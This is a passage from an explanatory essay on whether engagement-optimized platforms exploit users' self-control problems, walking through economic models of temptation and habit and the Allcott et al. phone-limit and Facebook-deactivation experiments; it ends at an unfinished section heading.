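# Evidence that engagement-optimized platforms exploit users' self-control problems, and what it implies for chatbots

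## How researchers tell unwanted use from enjoyed use

Engagement optimization means choosing content, design or a model's behavior by its measured effect on usage, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Social media companies rank posts and test new features largely this way, and some chatbot companies now do the same. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) write that over 5 billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day, and that many people report spending more time there than they would prefer.

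Critics take such figures as a sign that platforms exploit weak self-control, but people may also spend two hours a day on social media because they like it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to separate the minutes people are glad to have spent from the minutes they would have prevented if they could. Economists developed terms for this distinction when studying cigarettes, exercise and retirement savings, and the terms apply as readily to chatbots as to social media feeds.

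### Why time spent is a poor guide

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would put the bowl out of reach. A guest who emptied a bowl of salad might have welcomed the refill, so the host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest wants more.

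It is a mistake to assume that people want whatever they choose, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Amartya Sen criticized it in the 1970s, arguing that learning what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, extends his objection to recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), clicks and views collected in bulk mostly record fast emotional reactions, so software trained on them learns much more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

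Low use can also mislead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that autoplays tracks and profits from long listening. The paper shows that if livelier tracks hold this listener for longer, the listener can steer the service back to calm music only by engaging less often with the lively kind. The company might well mistake this drop in use for boredom, when the listener is trying to get a better product.

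Studies of single sessions show a similar pattern. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When both were in one model, the coefficient on length fell to 0.18. The sample is tiny, and participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could inflate both. But Ahmed and colleagues also review an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions in which duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt.

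People can be satisfied with how much time they spend on a platform and still want to change what they watch there. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. Only about a third of the goals people named were to watch less. About half were to watch something else, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones.

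### Temptation, naivete and habit

In economics, a self-control problem means consuming more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) model this in *Digital Addiction* by adding a temptation term to the value of use. In advance, a person weighs a product's benefits against its costs. At the moment of use, they choose as if every minute had some extra value. This extra value represents temptation, a pull that the person does not endorse before or after use.

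Suppose minute x of an evening session brings a benefit of 10 − 0.2x, which falls as the session goes on, while spending that minute on something else would bring a benefit of 4. Someone planning the evening in advance will want to stop after 30 minutes, when the two benefits are equal (10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4). If the person also feels a temptation of 4 in each minute, they will continue until 10 − 0.2x + 4 = 4, which happens at 50 minutes.

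The overuse lasts 20 minutes, during which the loss per minute rises from 0 to 4. The average loss is 2 per minute, so the total loss is 40 units. The planned 30-minute session would have been worth 90 units, at an average surplus of 3 per minute. The actual session is therefore worth 90 − 40 = 50 units.

This person uses the product for two thirds longer than planned and is still better off with it than without it. Temptation would have to reach 6, and the session 60 minutes, before the whole evening was worth nothing. Overuse and benefits can both be real, though people arguing about social media often cite one as if it ruled out the other. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of social media use in their 2020 experiment to self-control problems, and their later brief cites estimates that single platforms give Americans between 50 billion and over 300 billion dollars of value a year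 beyond what they pay.

Naivete means underestimating one's own future self-control problems. If the person in the example expects a temptation of 2 when it is actually 4, they forecast 40 minutes of use but spend 50. Naivete also weakens demand for commitment devices, which are restrictions people place on their own future choices, such as a time limit that is hard to override. A 30-minute limit would save this person 40 units, but they expect to exceed 30 minutes by only 10, at an average loss of 1 per minute, so they would pay at most 10 units for it. Someone who expected no temptation would pay nothing.

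Habit formation means that use today raises the demand for use tomorrow. Suppose every minute of yesterday's session adds 0.1 to the value of each minute today, and the person chooses today's use as if it had no effect on tomorrow's demand, which economists call projection bias in this setting. Daily use then settles at 60 minutes without temptation and 100 minutes with it. Habit formation has doubled the overuse from 20 minutes to 40, although the temptation is unchanged.

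Habit formation is not a problem in itself. People who practice an instrument this month enjoy it more next month, and Allcott and colleagues stress that habits can reflect learning or investment. They use "digital addiction" only for habit formation combined with self-control problems. Their term is not a medical diagnosis. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but has no entry for social media addiction.

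### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can't observe temptation directly, so they look for the evidence it would leave if someone repeatedly planned to spend 30 minutes on a platform but spent 50.

The easiest method is to ask people how much they would ideally use a product and compare their answers with a log of their actual use. But people have no incentive to answer carefully. They may give the answer that sounds respectable, or imagine an ideal evening without the tiredness and boredom of a real one. Researchers also can't tell from the gap alone what causes it. Someone may wish to use Instagram less but stay because all their friends are there. Allcott and colleagues treat such network effects as a separate reason why people use more social media than they would collectively prefer, and a personal time limit would do little about them.

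Forecasts of use are easier to check because they can be compared with what people then do. Researchers can remind participants of their recent use, ask them to predict the next few weeks and pay them for accuracy. If the predictions keep coming in too low, the natural explanation is naivete, meaning that participants underestimate their self-control problems. A single low prediction is weak evidence, because a rainy fortnight or a big news story could also raise use. Accurate forecasts do not rule out unwanted use. Someone who wants to spend 30 minutes on an app but knows they will spend 50 can predict their use correctly and still overuse it by 20 minutes.

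Take-up of commitment devices is stronger evidence because it involves a real choice. In the standard theory, people who trust their future selves have no reason to pay to limit their options. But people also sign up for odd reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 people contracts that would penalize them for missing a target for gym visits, with no reward for meeting it. Many accepted. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, and it is hard to think of a self-control problem that calls for both. Making people more aware of their inconsistency over time also reduced demand for the contracts, whereas the theory predicts an increase.

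Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants set and kept time limits for 12 weeks, rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Use of the limits also correlated with other signs of perceived self-control problems. This is a reasonable defense of their design, but it would not apply to a study that only counted sign-ups.

Low take-up of usage limits is weak evidence that people are content with how much they use a platform. Some people are unaware of their self-control problems and see no need for a limit. Others reject one because they cannot foresee when they will want an exception. Lukoff and colleagues point out that people can easily dismiss a weak limit with a tap, while a strict one frustrates them until they abandon it. The average take-up of a badly designed tool may therefore reflect its design more than whether its users want to limit their use.

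To detect habit formation, researchers pay people to cut down or abstain for a few weeks, stop paying, and watch what follows. If use stays lower, earlier use probably increased later use. A drop in willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up the product for a set time, points to the same conclusion. Neither result is enough to show addiction, since a runner who takes a month off may also run less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues list learning followed by forgetting, and friendships that fade when people neglect them, among the possible mechanisms. A person who stays away because of faded friendships may have lost something.

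None of this evidence shows how a platform's design affects use. To test that, researchers have to change the product for randomly chosen users, for example by switching off autoplay, and measure what happens to use. Even then, a fall in use does not show whether people wanted the lost minutes, because removing a useful feature such as the search box would also reduce use.

Timko and Adena (2026), in *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, came closer to separating unwanted use from enjoyed use by measuring what people would pay for an app as well as how long they used it. They built a plain version of a news app, a version with game-like rewards, a personalized algorithm and tailored notifications, and a third version that let users adjust those features or turn them off. According to *The Cost of Captured Attention*, a research blog's summary of the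 experiment, average use was under five minutes a day in the plain version, nearly ten with the full set of features and about six when users had the choice. People were willing to pay the least for the version with the full set of features, even though they used it the most.

If students had enjoyed the extra five minutes, we would expect the opposite. But the experiment ran for two weeks on a modest sample of students, and it tested several features together, so it can't show which one was responsible. A low price also doesn't establish that students were tempted, because some may have found the notifications annoying.

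### When maximizing engagement makes users worse off

Companies usually have plenty of data on how much people use their products, but very little on whether people are glad they used them. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what would happen if a company with such data sincerely tried to please its users. In their model, a user consumes items one after another, and an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" share control of the decision to continue. They treat system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants.

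Each item has a probability p, called the content's "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive system, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deliberating. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, it gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it remains interested with probability q.

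A session therefore has two parts. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user is done, but cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the parts gives

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

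$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A user who foresees negative welfare stays away, and both quantities are then zero. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the wanted part of the session is 10 items long and worth 5 units. Raising moreishness alone has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
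| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement climbs steadily while welfare falls, until the user abruptly goes "cold turkey". Engagement is highest at the point where the product has become worthless to the user. If the company had instead left p at zero and made the content interesting for longer, raising q until the wanted part reached 14 items, welfare would have risen to 7. The company sees an average of 14 items in both cases, so it cannot tell from session length alone whether a user's welfare is 7 or 1.

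In practice, content that appeals to impulse is often also better. If v rises one for one with p in the same example, welfare peaks at a moreishness of about 0.68 and a session of about 12 items. Engagement peaks at about 0.93 and 24 items, where welfare is again zero. Some moreishness therefore raises welfare, but a company that maximized engagement would go far beyond the level that is best for users.

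Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content either is more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without any impulse, as when someone sits through a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Conversely, maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

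One assumption in the model makes platforms look better: users know what a visit will be worth on average, so they never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. Naive users would keep coming back at a moreishness of 0.85 and lose about 0.7 units per visit. The model also leaves out habit formation. It can't show how moreish any real feed is, but it does suggest ways to find out. A company could insert breaks and see whether people leave at once, a sign that only impulse was keeping them there. It could also check whether satisfaction in surveys falls as sessions lengthen, or whether fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer.

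### What "exploit" has to mean

The charge that platforms exploit self-control problems combines three claims that need separate proof. The first is that users have a self-control problem, meaning they use the product more than they would have chosen in advance. The second is that the design worsens the problem, so the same people would overuse a different version less. The third is that the company chooses the design because it increases usage.

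Users may have a self-control problem, a platform's design may make it worse, and the company may have chosen that design to increase usage, but each of these can be true without the others. People can overuse a product that does nothing to tempt them. A feature may increase temptation even though engineers added it for an unrelated reason, and a company may try to increase usage with a feature that users love. Evidence about users' ideal use, their forecasts of their own use and their uptake of commitment devices helps show whether they have a self-control problem. To show that the design makes the problem worse, researchers must test a change to the product and also measure what users want. Evidence of the company's reasons must come from its experiments, its internal documents or the objective on which it trained a model.

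A company that runs A/B tests gives different versions of its product to random groups of users. If it keeps whichever versions produce longer sessions, it will drift toward moreish content when such content is available, even if nobody there intends this or is aware of it. Whether executives knew what they were selecting matters more for blame than for the effect on users.

The design claim depends on a distinction that Allcott and colleagues draw between addictive features and merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if users would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. In the earlier example of the evening session, a person who faces no temptation uses the product for 30 minutes and gets 90 units of value. A feature that raises the benefit of every minute by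 2 would lengthen the session to 40 minutes, and so would a feature that adds a temptation of 2, so a usage log would record the same increase for both. The session's value would rise to 160 with the first feature and fall to 80 with the second.

Many real features probably increase both the benefit and the temptation. One that adds 1 to each again produces a session of 40 minutes, of which 5 are overuse, but the session is worth 120. This person would keep the feature and might still like a time limit. Evidence that a feature causes some overuse therefore doesn't show that people would remove it. To find that out, researchers have to offer people the choice of removing it, ahead of time and away from the temptation.

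Whether use is unwanted may also depend on what someone came to do. Lukoff and colleagues had 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube use try three versions of a mobile app, each for a week. One opened on recommendations, one opened on a search box, and one let users switch between the two. Being able to switch gave users a greater sense of control and more satisfaction, and brought their viewing closer to their goals. Recommendations got in the way when people were looking for a programming tutorial, but were welcome once they had found it. A vote on whether to abolish recommendations would not have shown that it suited these users to keep them and decide when they appeared.

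## The 2020 experiment with payments and self-set time limits

Allcott and colleagues used almost all of these methods in a single experiment. From March to July 2020 they logged the phone use of about 2,000 American adults, asked them to forecast it, paid some of them to cut down and gave some of them a tool for setting their own time limits. They combined the results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, about twice the reduction they observed when people set limits. The apps stayed the same throughout, so the experiment addresses how much people overuse social media but can't show how much any feature contributes.

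### Payments and limits

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't reveal that the study was about phones or social media. More than 3 million people saw an ad and 26,101 clicked. After screening, consent and a baseline survey, 2,126 people entered the randomized part, and the analysis covers the 1,933 who completed it. All were between 18 and 64, and all used Android phones because outside developers can't build the same kind of time limit for iPhones.

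Every participant installed Phone Dashboard, a program that logged every five seconds which app was open, but not what the person was viewing in it. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, counting the browsers as one app. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these six apps, out of 333 minutes of total phone use. The researchers call time on the six apps social media use, although people also use browsers to shop, read and work.

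The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to cut down. Over three weeks, these participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut their daily average below a benchmark, up to $150. Cutting an hour a day for the 20 days that counted meant giving up 20 hours, so the rate was $2.50 per hour. Allcott and Gentzkow had helped run a 2018 study that paid people to leave Facebook altogether, but here participants could choose how much to cut down. The researchers announced the payment three weeks before it took effect to see whether people would prepare for it.

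A separate random draw gave 60 percent of participants access to time limits in Phone Dashboard. They could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Four out of five users either had to wait to extend the limit, for a period that varied at random, or could not extend it at all. Participants did not have to set limits and earned nothing for doing so. Since the two draws were independent, the researchers could estimate the effects of the payment and the limits separately.

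| Three weeks from | What happened | Effect of the payment on daily use |
|---|---|---|
| April 12 | Baseline, after survey 1 | none yet |
| May 3 | Survey 2; limits available, payment announced | −5 minutes |
| May 24 | Survey 3; payment in force | −56 minutes |
| June 14 | Survey 4; payment over | −19 minutes |
| July 5 | No further surveys; logging ends July 26 | −12 minutes |

### How people responded

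The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it was in force. Participants were willing to give up a large part of their time on these apps for $2.50 an hour, so those minutes can't have been worth much to them. After the payment stopped, reductions of 19 and then 12 minutes a day persisted, which is the experiment's evidence of habit formation.

Participants expected this before the payment began, predicting that it would cut their use by 52 minutes a day and that some of the reduction would last. But they hardly acted on these predictions. Someone who plans ahead should start cutting down before the payment begins, because a weaker habit makes it easier to use the apps less during the paid weeks. Participants used the apps only 5 minutes a day less in the weeks before, and most of that reduction came right after the announcement, whereas someone planning ahead would have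 cut down mostly just before the payment started. The researchers take this as a sign of projection bias.

Access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The reduction was still 19 minutes in the last week, so the effect was probably not just novelty. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if participants had never extended them, so participants often overrode the limits they had set.

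Participants with limits also moved some of their time elsewhere. They spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps and reported about 4 more minutes on the same six services on other devices. A person who replaces Facebook with a game may gain little. The payment, by contrast, caused no detectable shift to other apps, and participants reported using the six services less on their other devices too. Allcott and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

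Some evidence suggests that people did not miss the minutes they lost. The researchers asked participants by what percentage they would ideally have changed their phone use over the past three weeks. The payment shrank the gap between ideal and actual use by 9 percentage points, and the limits shrank it by 5. Both groups also reported less often that they had used their phone longer than intended. People with limits came to rate their phone as better for their lives. The payment did not change this rating, even though it cut use by more than twice as much as the limits did. This may be because people used their limits to cut the minutes they valued least, or because they liked feeling in control.

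In survey 3, participants who had the limits chose between keeping them for another three weeks and giving them up for various sums of money. On average, they turned down $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58 percent turned down some money, and 20 percent turned down more than $10.

The control group, which had neither payment nor limits, underestimated its use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent, even though the researchers had just reminded these people of their recent use and offered them money for an accurate forecast. The average error is small, since individual forecasts were typically off by about half an hour in either direction, according to the appendix to Allcott and colleagues' paper. But the underestimate recurred in survey after survey while actual use was fairly steady, so a temporary rise in use can't explain it. People in the group appear to have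 been naive about their future use, but only slightly.

### Two figures for take-up

About 89 percent of people with access to the limits had a binding limit at some point in the 12 weeks, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks, which began three weeks after the final survey. Allcott and colleagues report the first figure in their 2026 brief and the second in the paper's introduction. The 78 percent figure is better evidence of lasting demand because it leaves out people who tried a limit and dropped it.

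A limit counts as "binding" if it would have cut a person's use of at least one app on at least one day of the baseline period, which is a weak condition. Someone who normally spent 40 minutes a day on YouTube, once spent two hours, and then set a 90-minute limit would be among the 89 percent. The 22-minute reduction is therefore a better measure of how much people wanted to restrict themselves than either figure.

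### The model

To get from these results to a share of all use, the researchers need a model of how people choose. Let x be a person's daily use in a three-week period t, and let s be a "habit stock" that sums up past use. The stock evolves according to

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the part that survives from one period to the next. The value a person gets from use, judged in advance, is

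$$u_t = \frac{\eta}{2}x_t^2 + \zeta x_t s_t + \phi s_t + (\xi_t - p_t)\,x_t$$

Here η is negative, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The term with ζ makes an hour more attractive to someone with a stronger habit, and φ captures any lasting good or harm from the habit itself. The term ξ is how much a person likes the apps in general, and p is the price of an hour, which is normally zero but was $2.50 for people whose payment fell by that much with each hour of use.

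At the moment of use, people choose as if the value were u + γx, where γ is temptation in dollars per hour. When they forecast their behavior, they expect to choose as if it were u + γ̃x, where γ̃ is the temptation they perceive. They are fully naive if γ̃ is zero, and they predict their temptation correctly if γ̃ equals γ.

People may also think about the future. If V stands for the value of all later periods, the full choice in condensed form is

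$$\max_{x_t}\; u_t + \gamma x_t + \alpha V(s_t) + (1-\alpha)\,V(\tilde{s})$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the habit stock that people correctly expect to build up and α is projection bias. With α = 0, people take full account of how today's use will change their habit. With α = 1 they act as if the habit stock will stay where it is, and then nothing they do today affects V. The experiment puts α at about 0.9, because use in the last days before the payment fell by only 12 percent of what full foresight would have produced. The researchers set it to 1 in their main estimate, which changes the result very little and reduces the choice to

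$$x_t = \frac{\zeta s_t + \xi_t - p_t + \gamma}{-\eta}$$

### From 22 minutes to 48

The payment put a price of $2.50 on each hour of use and cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.93 hours. The price-response parameter −η is the ratio of the price to this reduction, 2.50 / 0.93 = 2.68.

The researchers then assume that limits remove temptation completely and do nothing else. They use the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, before habits had time to change. This was 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours), slightly more than the 12-week average of 22 minutes. Temptation therefore comes to 2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 per hour, which means a tax of that size would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen in advance. By the same calculation, the 6-minute forecasting error comes to $0.27 per hour, so participants underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

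Habit formation comes from the weeks after the payment. The reduction went from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then to 12.3. Each minute that people cut in one three-week period therefore cut 19.2 / 55.9 = 0.34 minutes from the next. If the habit stock consisted only of the latest period's use, the effect would have shrunk by the same factor again, to less than 7 minutes. It shrank more slowly because part of the older stock survives, and the difference between the two ratios gives the surviving part:

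$$\rho = \frac{12.3}{19.2} - \frac{19.2}{55.9} \approx 0.30$$

Now suppose that temptation disappeared for good. Use would fall by 24.3 minutes at once. This would weaken the habit, which would lower use further, which would weaken the habit again. When a person's use is constant, the habit stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times that use. Each unit of habit stock raises use by ζ/(−η), which the researchers estimate at 1.15. Every minute of lasting reduction therefore brings another 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 minutes with it, and the total reduction Δ must satisfy

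$$\Delta = 24.3 + 0.49\,\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{24.3}{0.51} \approx 48$$

Out of 153 minutes, 48 is 31 percent. Habit formation has doubled the overuse.

This doubling is the weakest step, and the experiment's results can be used to test it. If limits remove temptation and habits then fade, the effect of the limits should grow over time. The estimates above imply that it should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 41 in the following periods, but it shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension. They suggest that habits may respond differently to prices than to self-control tools, or that people slowly lost the motivation to use the limits and this outweighed the weakening of the habit. If motivation faded, 48 minutes could still be the right estimate of how much temptation adds to use, but it is too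 high if habits work differently under limits.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The other important assumption, that limits remove all temptation, pushes the estimate down. Participants with limits still said that they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 percent less, compared with 15 percent in the group without limits. Going by these answers, the limits removed only about 38 percent of the problem. Allcott and colleagues work out what follows from this and from several other ways of measuring temptation:

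| Basis for the estimate of temptation | Overuse, minutes per day | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of limits (main estimate) | 48 | 34 to 75 |
| Effect of limits, allowing for other devices | 57 | 40 to 97 |
| Effect of limits, if they removed 38 percent of temptation | 123 | 85 to 155 |
| What people gave up to keep the limits | 62 | 43 to 103 |
| The same, if limits removed 38 percent of temptation | 43 | 30 to 71 |
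| What people gave up to get the payment scheme | 71 | 49 to 116 |
| Effect of limits, sample reweighted to resemble US adults | 52 | 32 to 112 |

Most of the alternative estimates are higher than 48, so the researchers call their main figure conservative. But every estimate uses the same model of habit formation, so all of them are too high if limits don't weaken habits the way the payment did. The model also assumes that demand is linear and that habits decay at a constant rate, and the experiment was too short to test either assumption over months or years.

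The figure of 123 minutes is hard to believe because it would mean that people want to give up four fifths of their time on these apps. In the baseline survey, 42 percent said they used their phone the right amount, and even those who said they used it too much wanted to cut their use by only 34 percent on average. Participants as a whole wanted to cut their phone use by 19 percent and their use of Facebook, the app they most wanted to use less, by 22 percent.

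These survey answers fall between the 16 percent of use that limits removed and the 31 percent that the model estimated. They are imperfect, as any stated ideal is. Still, the experiment can fairly be read as showing that between a sixth and a third of use is overuse, though only the lower end of that range comes directly from logged behavior.

### Who overuses, and what it costs

Individual participants differ widely from the average. To estimate these differences, the researchers assume that participants who set tighter limits face more temptation. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32 percent, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The paper has 26 percent in the lowest group. This method probably misplaces some people, because someone who badly overuses Instagram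 without realizing it will set a loose limit or none and appear to have no problem.

The brief also estimates that overuse costs people in the United States about $20 billion a year. It values temptation at $1.09 an hour. The first minute of overuse costs people almost nothing and the last costs them the full rate, so the average cost is half of $1.09 an hour. For 24.3 minutes of overuse a day, this comes to about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks. Multiplying by 254 million American social media users and by the number of three-week periods in a year gives $20.3 billion. The paper's estimate was $19.2 billion, based on the same $4.62 and an older count of 240 million users.

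The loss is about $80 per person a year, which is modest for a problem that supposedly accounts for 31 percent of people's use. It is small because people gain little from those minutes and would gain little from whatever they did instead. Even a much larger loss would be compatible with the large overall benefits that the brief also cites.

The $20 billion figure is rough. It uses the 24-minute effect, which leaves out habit formation, and it treats every American user as an average participant in the experiment. It also omits φ, the lasting effect of the habit, which the researchers could not estimate. The true cost could be higher if people enjoy more peace of mind after a year of lighter use, or lower if they regret having lost touch with friends.

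Participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks of limits, which is close to the calculated $4.62 and appears to confirm the model, but the agreement is partly luck. Their forecasts suggest they expected the limits to save them only about 10 minutes a day, less than half the actual reduction. If they gave up $4.20 for 10 minutes a day, the price they put on each minute of overuse must have been considerably higher than the one in the model.

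### Who took part, and when

Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the ad clicked on it, and those who stayed were willing to let researchers log their phones for months. They were younger than American adults overall, with an average age of 34, and more of them were women and college graduates. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences raises the estimate from 48 minutes to 52, but it can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as a special interest in one's own phone habits. On the other hand, they excluded anyone who already used an app to limit phone use, about 5 percent of the sample, and we would most expect these people to want limits.

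The experiment also began during the first lockdowns of the pandemic. In the baseline survey, 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, and 78 percent said they had more free time. It is less clear whether self-control problems grew. Participants recalled wanting to cut their use by slightly more in 2019 than they did in 2020, but they also recalled their phones improving their lives more in 2019. Memories of the previous year are weak evidence. It is more reassuring that the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable from May to July, while daily life was changing.

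The way people came to set their limits probably matters more. In a survey, Allcott and colleagues asked participants what limits they would like for each app, then had them activate the feature and encouraged them to enter those limits. At the start, only 23 percent had been moderately or very interested in limiting their phone use. The researchers expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Hardly anyone uses the limits already built into most phones, which supports this view, although those limits are also easier to override.

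Badly chosen limits might increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, a newsletter article, describes a series of experiments in which people who set themselves a limit generally spent more time on an app, perhaps because the limit became a target. Only very low limits reduced use. But these tasks lasted minutes, such as a five-minute session on Pinterest. In the 2020 experiment, which covered 12 weeks of ordinary life and used limits that closed the app, use went down.

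Nobody under 18 took part, although much of the public argument is about children. The effects were similar among participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but they could still differ for 14-year-olds. Teenagers may have weaker self-control, and they may also get more out of social media.

The six apps did not include TikTok, and short video has grown enormously since 2020. *Just One More Clip*, an economics paper, suggests this could matter because each decision covers only a few seconds of video, so the temptation is still there when the next clip begins and the person never gets to decide without it. Someone choosing whether to start a two-hour film has to think about a period that outlasts the temptation. If this is right, the 2020 figures are too low for the feeds people use now. We can't check this with the experiment's data because it did not compare formats.

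### Does setting a limit prove a self-control problem?

The experiment's main evidence of self-control problems is that people chose to restrict themselves. In the gym study described earlier, Carrera and colleagues gave the most serious reason to doubt this kind of evidence. They offered people a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet between 32 and 64 percent chose it, depending on the target. When the condition was instead to visit fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, 27 to 34 percent still chose the conditional offer.

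The researchers ruled out the simplest explanation, that people mixed up the two offers or had stopped paying attention. They think people misjudge what such an offer is worth, and that some feel they ought to accept. Errors matter here because they don't cancel out. If nobody in a group had a self-control problem, the correct number of takers would be zero, so any mistake would raise it.

Carrera and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much people value an incentive to change. Errors in these valuations go in both directions, so they tend to average out. In the gym study, this measure showed that people knew they had a self-control problem. But it was unrelated to who took the contracts, and the researchers estimate that those who did lost between $8 and $19 on average.

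Allcott and colleagues had included a measurement of this kind, and it is the best part of their reply. Before the payment began, they asked participants to choose between the payment scheme and various fixed sums. The average participant expected to earn about $3 a day from the scheme and would have given up about $1 worth of enjoyment to do so, so it should have been worth about $1.94 a day to someone without a self-control problem. Participants valued it at $3.20, more than they expected to earn from it. The $1.26 difference between these two values is what they would pay to have their future selves use their phones less. It implies a temptation of $1.61 an hour, compared with $1.09 from the limits.

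In the phone study, Allcott and colleagues found that people who put a higher price on changing their behavior also set tighter limits, with a correlation of 0.47, whereas contracts and prices were unrelated in the gym study. Heavy users may inflate the phone study's correlation because they have more minutes to cut in both cases. But people who set tighter limits also scored higher on a questionnaire about addictive phone use and had a stronger wish to use their phones less, and random errors would not produce that pattern.

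It is harder to rule out that participants answered to please the researchers. Only 5 of the roughly 2,050 participants, picked in advance by a computer, had their choices about money carried out, so for nearly everyone a virtuous answer cost nothing. A desire to look disciplined would push everyone's answers in the same direction, which would also raise the average price. It explains the logs of actual use less well. Participants with the tool could loosen a limit for the next day whenever they wanted or switch the feature off for good, and only about 4 percent switched it off. Six weeks after the last survey, when nobody was asking about their limits any more, they were still spending 19 minutes a day less on the six apps than people who had never received the tool.

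## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 study that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. About 80 percent of them thought the break had been good for them, and they said they were still using Facebook less several weeks after it ended. Yet the median participant had wanted $100 to leave, which is an oddly large amount to ask for if the break was so good for people.

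Unlike a time limit, deactivating an account removes the time people value along with the time they regret, so it is a poor way to measure how much of their use they regret. It does let researchers compare what people expected from a month without Facebook with what they thought of it afterwards.

### Four weeks off

In autumn 2018 the researchers ran Facebook ads that offered $30 for a study of internet browsing. About 1.9 million people saw the ads, and 2,743 who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day reached the stage of the study where they were offered money to leave. The researchers asked each person to name the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook until November 8, two days after the midterm elections. A computer had already chosen an offer for each person. People who asked for less than their offer had to leave and received the full offer, while people who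 asked for more kept Facebook and received nothing.

This procedure gives people a reason to name their true price, because the price they name decides only whether they leave, not how much they are paid. If someone would leave for $60, asking for $110 would make them miss out on an offer of $102, and asking for $20 could mean they have to leave for $30.

The computer offered $102 to about a third of participants at random and nothing to almost everyone else. Chance therefore decided who left among the 61 percent who had asked for less than $102. Of these, the 580 people offered $102 formed the treatment group, and the 1,081 offered nothing formed the control group. Both groups leave out the people who valued Facebook most.

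A deactivated account comes back as soon as its owner logs in, so the researchers checked the treatment group's profile pages about four times a day. The accounts were inactive in 90 percent of the checks. Participants estimated that they gained about 60 minutes a day. They also reported spending less time on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

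Almost four weeks after the break, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app about 11 minutes less per day than the control group, a difference of 22 percent. But many participants were guessing. Among iPhone users, who copied the number from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8 percent and could have been due to chance.

The profile checks don't depend on participants' memory. Both groups had to deactivate for a day at the end of the experiment, and a week later 11 percent of the treatment group had not come back, compared with 3 percent of the control group. After nine weeks the figures were 5 and 2.5 percent. Some people clearly changed their habits, but the true drop in average use may be well below 22 percent.

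### Three prices

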